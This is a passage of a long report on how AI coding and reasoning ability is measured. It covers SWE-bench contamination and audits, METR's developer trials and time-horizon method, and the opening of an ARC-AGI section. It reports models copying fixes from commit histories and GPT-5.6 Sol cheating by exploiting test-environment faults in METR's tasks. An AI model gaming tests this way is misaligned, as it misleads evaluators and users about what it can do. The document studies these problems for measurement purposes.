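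In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the set was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

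A model can score 80% even though 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks are too easy. Their tests let incomplete or mistaken fixes pass. The engineers classified 9.4% of the benchmark as mainly having this fault. About 25% has other faults. If those tasks were impossible to solve legitimately, models that scored above roughly 75% must have guessed what the tests required, remembered it or looked it up.

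According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes). Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, checked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and found that it had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

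In these second-hand figures, retrieved answers accounted for about 55 of the model's 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Copying therefore makes a score untrustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the model was incapable of the work.

### Why the scores rose

Memorisation, targeted training and faulty grading can all raise a SWE-bench score, as can better programming. A model that has memorised the fixes will do worse on new bugs of the same kind. Targeted training on other GitHub issues should help with new bugs too, but perhaps not with designing a program from scratch. People can detect faulty grading by reading the patches and checking whether they agree with the test results. A model that has become a better programmer should also do better on new bugs and on other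 kinds of programming.

Early researchers thought contamination was a minor problem. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original paper's claim that a task's difficulty did not depend on the date of the issue. If models had memorised older issues, one might expect those issues to be easier. But this was weak evidence against contamination, because the best model at the time solved only about 45 of the 2,294 tasks.

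Wu, He and colleagues (2026) later tried to measure the effect of contamination in *BenchChecker*. They classed a task as contaminated if a model's training data included the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Removing such tasks from Verified lowered the scores of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8%, which would take a score of 75% down to 66%. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

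The overall fall was as large as 42.5% for the best entries using models from 2023, but had shrunk to 5.2% by 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can still reflect real trends despite the contamination. This seems right, since most of the fixes are older than 2023 and nearly every model had a chance to see them. The exact percentages are less certain, because a fix counts as clean if later programmers replaced it, and code that needs frequent rewriting may be harder to repair.

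In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects but kept the bugs. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the bug and paraphrased the issue. A name like QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini going from 46.8% to 35.6%. They tested each change separately on three of the models and found that renaming lowered scores the most, while paraphrasing the issue had little effect.

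A disguise could also lower scores by making the code harder to understand, since QuerySet describes its purpose better than LedgerSuite does. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests the disguise lowered scores on Verified by making familiar code unfamiliar. But they tested only one model, and a loss in the same proportion would have been four or five tasks, so chance could have offset it.

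Recall is easy to overestimate because models can also guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks, but also up to 53% on files outside the benchmark. It also cites an older problem unrelated to training data. Aleithan and colleagues found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was already in the text of the issue or its comments.

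There is much less evidence about targeted training. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes training small models specifically to resolve issues and testing that skill only on Verified. A higher score in such an experiment can't show whether the model got better at other programming. The large AI companies publish little about what they train on, so outsiders don't know how much of the rise in scores came from practice on this kind of task.

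None of these corrections comes close to explaining the whole rise on Verified, from 33% in August 2024 to 81% in early 2026. Even the largest loss Chen and colleagues measured is less than a third of that rise. OpenAI criticizes the benchmark but says it gave a strong signal of progress after its release. The signal was much weaker near the top of the scale. The six-point gain before the audit equals 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought nearly impossible without inside knowledge. By then, a lead of two or three points gave a buyer very little evidence about which model was the better programmer.

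### Would maintainers merge the patches?

A patch that passes the tests may still be too badly written to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches as they would in real life. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The study covers 95 Verified tasks and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

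Project maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Some of the rest had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the bug.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. On this scale, the automatic grader's scores were on average 24.2 points higher than the maintainers', compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

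The result is strong evidence that a score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues. The models may still be able to write acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises after getting comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

The study provides weaker evidence about trends. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

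METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one. Differences in method and sample could explain why this appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. OpenAI also chose the tasks that o3 kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common, and 27 issues are too few to rule out an error rate of 15%.

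### Do the tools save programmers time?

Even an acceptable patch saves no time if explaining the task and checking the result take longer than doing the work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this with a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI tools were allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

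The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The slowdown surprised METR too, because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

The trial doesn't show that the benchmark measured bug fixing wrongly. These developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had high standards, so an AI tool may have had less to contribute. The same tools might have saved time for someone new to a project. The estimated slowdown was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

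A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

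Tasks like that would have shown the largest time savings, so the true effect is probably bigger than the estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged participation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the data suggest that recent models do speed up developers materially. That is plausible, but the size of the speedup can't be determined from this trial.

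### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect through to finished products. They combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on which tools each one used. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

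The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents finish a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

The gains shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software. Developers who used all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published 1.3 times as many releases.

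Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose for illustration that the two count equally at a single stage, and set both to 1 at the start:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

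If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. Further gains have to come from more human effort, or from AI that also takes over reviewing.

More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves. Its comparisons are not randomised, so a developer may have adopted a tool just as a busy project began. The researchers matched developers on earlier activity and ran placebo tests to limit this problem.

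Solving a SWE-bench task is like writing a pull request that nobody has reviewed yet, which is the stage of software development where AI helped most. So a model's score could measure bug fixing accurately and still be a poor predictor of how much useful software people will release.

### After Verified and Pro

No single test clearly replaced Verified after OpenAI retracted its support for Pro. Wu et al. and Chen et al. still used Verified in their experiments in the autumn of 2026, partly because so many results exist for it. Anthropic kept reporting results on the SWE-bench family, but according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), its release notes for Opus 4.7 describe excluding problems that showed signs of memorisation.

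OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. *SWE Atlas* partly meets this goal. Its code still comes from open-source projects, but experts write the instructions and a detailed marking rubric. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, which OpenAI considered a flaw in the older benchmarks. This is less of a problem with a good rubric, because a marker can accept several reasonable solutions where a hidden test might accept only one. *SWE Atlas* also compares models' patches with the originals and finds little sign of copying, but acknowledges that this can't rule out contamination.

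Other evaluations use different kinds of tasks. Terminal-Bench tests how well models operate in a command-line environment (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*). METR times software tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete.

SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live keep the original format and continually add recent issues, so answers have less time to leak. Chen and colleagues object that such collections are small and cover fewer kinds of problem. Changing the tasks also makes scores hard to compare over time, as it did for SPEC. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of Verified but only 17% of the recent SWE-rebench tasks. Disguising the code accounted for 11 points of this 30-point gap, and much of the rest may be because the newer bugs were harder to fix.

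## METR's time horizon: timed software tasks as a measure of autonomy

A SWE-bench score is the percentage of bugs a model fixed. It doesn't show how hard the bugs were, or how the result compares with a percentage on another test. METR proposed rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which works for many kinds of task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR uses human times only to rate how hard each task is, unlike a US labour study of 1899, which compared how long the same work took by hand and by machine.

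*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though many people who saw the chart thought it meant that the model could work alone for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures autonomy only in the sense that nobody helps the model between the instructions and the finished work.

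### Timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. METR wrote 66 that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. It needed these very short tasks because GPT-3 failed all the longer ones. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task in the suite is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

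Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempted most of the longer tasks. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' estimates of the length.

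Almost half of the contractors' attempts failed, and METR left those out of the timings because many failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some contractors got bored or were interrupted, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since it drops the people who struggled most. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, which they consider artificially low. It was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. A model with a longer horizon has therefore not necessarily overtaken skilled people.

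### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people take to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight, so that twenty variants of a puzzle don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

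For example, METR's early estimates put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. METR has since replaced these values, so the calculation here is only an illustration. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.42 doublings, so β is ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41, and the odds fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The formula gives the model a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task, which is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, and a 63% chance on a two-hour task.

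Because the curve is this shallow, small changes in success rates change the horizon substantially. If the model's success rate at 289 minutes rose from 50% to 55% and the curve's slope stayed the same, its horizon would lengthen by about 40%, to nearly seven hours.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Someone who could identify the tasks it always completed could delegate those with some confidence.

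Many jobs need more than 50% reliability. In the original paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Epoch AI extended the curve for a model with a one-hour horizon and got a 99% horizon of under a minute, but noted that the data are too thin to rely on at that level. According to a METR note by one of the paper's main authors, measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The note also cautions against treating the 80% figure as an independent measurement, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure.

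### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, more than eleven doublings. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast, every 204 days.

They trust this trend more than any single horizon. If the suite includes two-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will change little. Similarly, a constant error in the assumed working year would not have changed the wage trend.

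The trend also matters more than the starting horizon for forecasting. Kwa and colleagues started from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and estimated when models would reach one working month, or 167 hours. Halving the starting horizon would delay that date by about seven months, but if the horizon took twice as long to double, the delay would be almost five years. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon on software tasks was mid-2029, assuming the trend continued.

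### Bug fixes, messy tasks and other fields

Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation with six models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates explain the difference. OpenAI's annotators had estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Without that preparation, METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes.

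If the easy tasks take longer than their labels say, the measured horizons of weak models are too short, while those of strong models are hardly affected. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Errors in task lengths can therefore also distort the trend if they are larger at one end of the scale.

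To see whether the tasks were too tidy, METR gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 kinds of "messiness" it had, such as involving a novel situation, using up a limited resource or requiring real-time coordination. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than task length alone predicted, by about eight percentage points for each point of messiness. But they improved at a similar pace on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both the tidier and the messier half rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

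This gives the trend some support, but even METR's messier tasks are fairly clean. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues say writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Progress could be slower on work that messy, and the comparison would not show it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, several outside programming. For many of the benchmarks, only overall scores were public, and these aren't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope β. In those cases, METR set β to 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score.

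On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates programs through the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

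A model with a 100-minute horizon on software would therefore have a horizon of one to two and a half minutes on visual computer use, so a horizon means little unless the kind of work is stated. The agreement about exponential growth is more impressive because it covers different skills, but the doubling times range from two to 20 months and don't support a single rate for AI in general. Some of the inputs were also rough. For example, the researcher estimated the times for one mathematics contest partly from having sat it four times. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon.

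A time horizon is meaningful only where the time people need for a task is a good predictor of how well AI does on it, and for some tasks it isn't. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. Similarly, o1's success on a set of freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to the price of the job, even though one would expect price to reflect hours of work.

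### What the contractors didn't know

METR's contractors started each task without the knowledge of the project that most employees have. To measure the effect, METR gave outside contractors some issues from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. If that ratio held generally, a task rated at two hours would take someone who knew the project about 7 to 24 minutes.

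The ratio comes from only four issues. METR chooses the tasks in its suite to be easy for outsiders but didn't choose these issues that way, so the right correction for the suite is probably smaller. METR accepts the general point and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. AI results on the repository's issues also fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. No model managed it in about 30 attempts.

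Most work also depends on other people and on information that isn't in the instructions. Most emails, to use Epoch AI's example, take less than an hour to write, but an AI model with a one-hour horizon can't simply take over someone's inbox, because it doesn't know which jobs the person wants or what was agreed in conversation. None of the tasks in METR's original suite required working with anyone else, and few had severe consequences for a single mistake.

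Epoch AI also cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's argument that computers would have had horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s if METR had measured chess. Converting chess ratings to human time is speculative, but the objection is sound, since people could infer almost nothing about other work from a high horizon in chess. Epoch AI concludes that METR's doubling time is more informative than the horizon of any particular model.

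METR largely agrees with these critics about the level of the time horizon. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program marks it. In METR's trial, experienced developers were slowed down by AI tools that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of about an hour.

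### Training on the kind of work that METR measures

Developers train models on tasks that a program can score, because the scores can serve directly as feedback. A program can also score METR's tasks. In a note for METR, the main author concedes that, to avoid overestimating models' real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks, and that this is hard.

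Most of METR's tasks are private, but METR has publicly described their subjects, so a laboratory could still train on similar tasks. The resulting skill may be real, but if laboratories concentrate on this kind of work, the time-horizon trend will overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

To check whether leaked answers had affected its estimates, METR (2026) recalculated horizons in March 2026 without the roughly 15% of tasks that were public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10% or less. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate. Its horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on the five public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised those five. Opus 4.6 also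 did especially well on other problems of the same type, so METR thinks its scores on the public ones were probably legitimate.

### Too few long tasks

In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly one to five hours, but the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Replying to the critique *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's paper explained that the team had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to make. That was reasonable for measuring growth from seconds to hours, but it left little evidence for comparing two models released a few months apart.

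In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had been timed on only five of them. The table shows how the estimates changed for some models.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
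| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. Over the 29 months between their releases, those ratios imply a doubling every 6.2 months and every 4.9 months, respectively. Across all the models METR retested, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

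METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old values to the new series. This resembles the chaining in Nordhaus's computer index, except that METR needed no conversion factor because both suites measure task length in human minutes. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. The choice of tasks therefore has little effect on the six-year trend but a considerable effect on the trend of the last two years, which most claims that progress has sped up rely on.

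Missing human timings add to the doubt about acceleration, because researchers have to estimate how long untimed tasks take. If they estimate twice the true time for the longest tasks, the newest models' horizons will be too long but GPT-4's will not, which overstates growth by up to one doubling. METR's Tom Cunningham raised this problem, and the main author's note for METR acknowledges it.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. He reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to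 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the fast growth measured in those years may come from the scale itself. This explains the later rise from two hours for o3 to more than five for Opus 4.5 less well, because both horizons lie beyond that stretch.

### The end of the scale in 2026

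As models began to solve the longest tasks, METR's estimates came to depend on details of the calculation. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes from its fitting procedure because it considered the penalty a mistake. The change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less.

METR found that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When it altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. With perfect results on the short tasks, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

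The task lengths were uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR has little confidence in the exact size. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, which suggests that the high values aren't due to a few extreme overestimates.

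In April, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Errors in the estimates for different models tend to go in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the confidence intervals suggest, but a small lead in the ranking still means very little.

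The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and adds that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

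A different problem arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had seen from any other public model tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
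|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Even at the fastest doubling time in METR's January estimates, the gap between the lowest and highest values equals more than a year of progress. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might also have been able to solve the problem properly. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

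METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, citing benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but METR was using the trend to assess a model that its own test could no longer measure reliably. This approach would have made it hard to recognise a model that had jumped ahead.

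### The longer suite and evidence from real work

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

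METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said that much more work was needed. Such tasks address the complaint that METR tested only work that a program can mark. But human judges can disagree, and it is hard to time a project that has no clear end.

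In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. He writes that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

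This evidence is useful because it tests whether the horizon forecasts anything outside the suite. The claim about slower growth is less certain. At a doubling time of four months, horizons should double only about once between June and October, and a change in the kinds of work staff gave the models could hide or exaggerate that growth. The claim that horizons are shorter on real work is easier to believe, because METR's own studies of messy tasks and unfamiliar code suggest the same.

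## ARC-AGI: one kind of puzzle as a test of general intelligence

METR's tasks resemble the work that developers train their models to do, so practice may explain part of a longer time horizon. François Chollet tried to build a test on which practice would not help. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI, consists of small coloured puzzles with no commercial value. AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, a loosely defined term for AI that can do or learn whatever people can.

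### Why the test is narrow

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to the habit of comparing AI systems with people at board games and video games. Skill at one task depends heavily on what a system knew beforehand and how much it practised. With unlimited training data, developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like without making it better at learning other tasks.

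François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill across a range of tasks, which he calls the *scope*. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, and *experience* is what it then sees of the task. The definition also accounts for *generalisation difficulty*, which is how far the situations the system must handle differ from those it has seen. Suppose two systems with the same priors become equally good at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, though they would score the same on a test of skill alone.

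A fair comparison must therefore control for what each test-taker already knows. Nobody can equalise what a person and a language model know about law or chemistry. Chollet limited ARC to a few kinds of prior knowledge that he considered close to innate in people, such as a grasp of objects and simple geometry, and gave each puzzle its own rule. Adding chemistry questions would make the test broader, but a system that already had extensive chemistry knowledge could then score well even if it was poor at learning. Salaudeen and colleagues found this problem in GPQA, where a high score might reflect either reasoning or memory.

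For several years ARC did seem to distinguish solving unfamiliar problems from doing well on exams. The best scores on the MMLU exam roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that training larger language models on more data did little to raise ARC scores. ARC scores jumped in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, and capable coding agents followed within about a year. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the test, claims that no other benchmark identified this change as precisely. The foundation is an interested party, and one event can't establish predictive validity. Still, ARC results in 2023 gave good reason to doubt that rising exam scores meant models could solve unfamiliar problems.

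### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to six. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One example of a rule, from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure.

In the first pair, the input is a black grid with a red shape of six cells and two blue shapes of two cells each. Only the red shape remains in the output. The rule might be to keep red, to delete blue or to keep the largest shape. In the second pair, the blue shape has seven cells and the red one has three, and only the blue shape remains. This eliminates both colour rules. The solver then gets a new input with a green shape of five cells, a yellow one of four and a single red cell. The solver must draw the complete output grid, with the green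 shape in its original position and every other cell black.

If the largest shape was on the left in both pairs, the rule could instead be to keep whatever is on the left. Some real puzzles are ambiguous in this way, so ARC Prize allows two attempts and requires only one to be correct, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

### Harder puzzles, then games

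ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles still use coloured grids, but they combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use shapes as symbols. People need about 300 seconds for each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The goals listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) include a wider useful range of scores and fewer puzzles that a program can solve by near-trivial means. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, and ARC Prize kept the ones that at least two people had solved.

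ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a way to select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning and carry out a plan. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. They also checked whether any two games were too similar, which was probably the case if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

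The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with the median person who finished the level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

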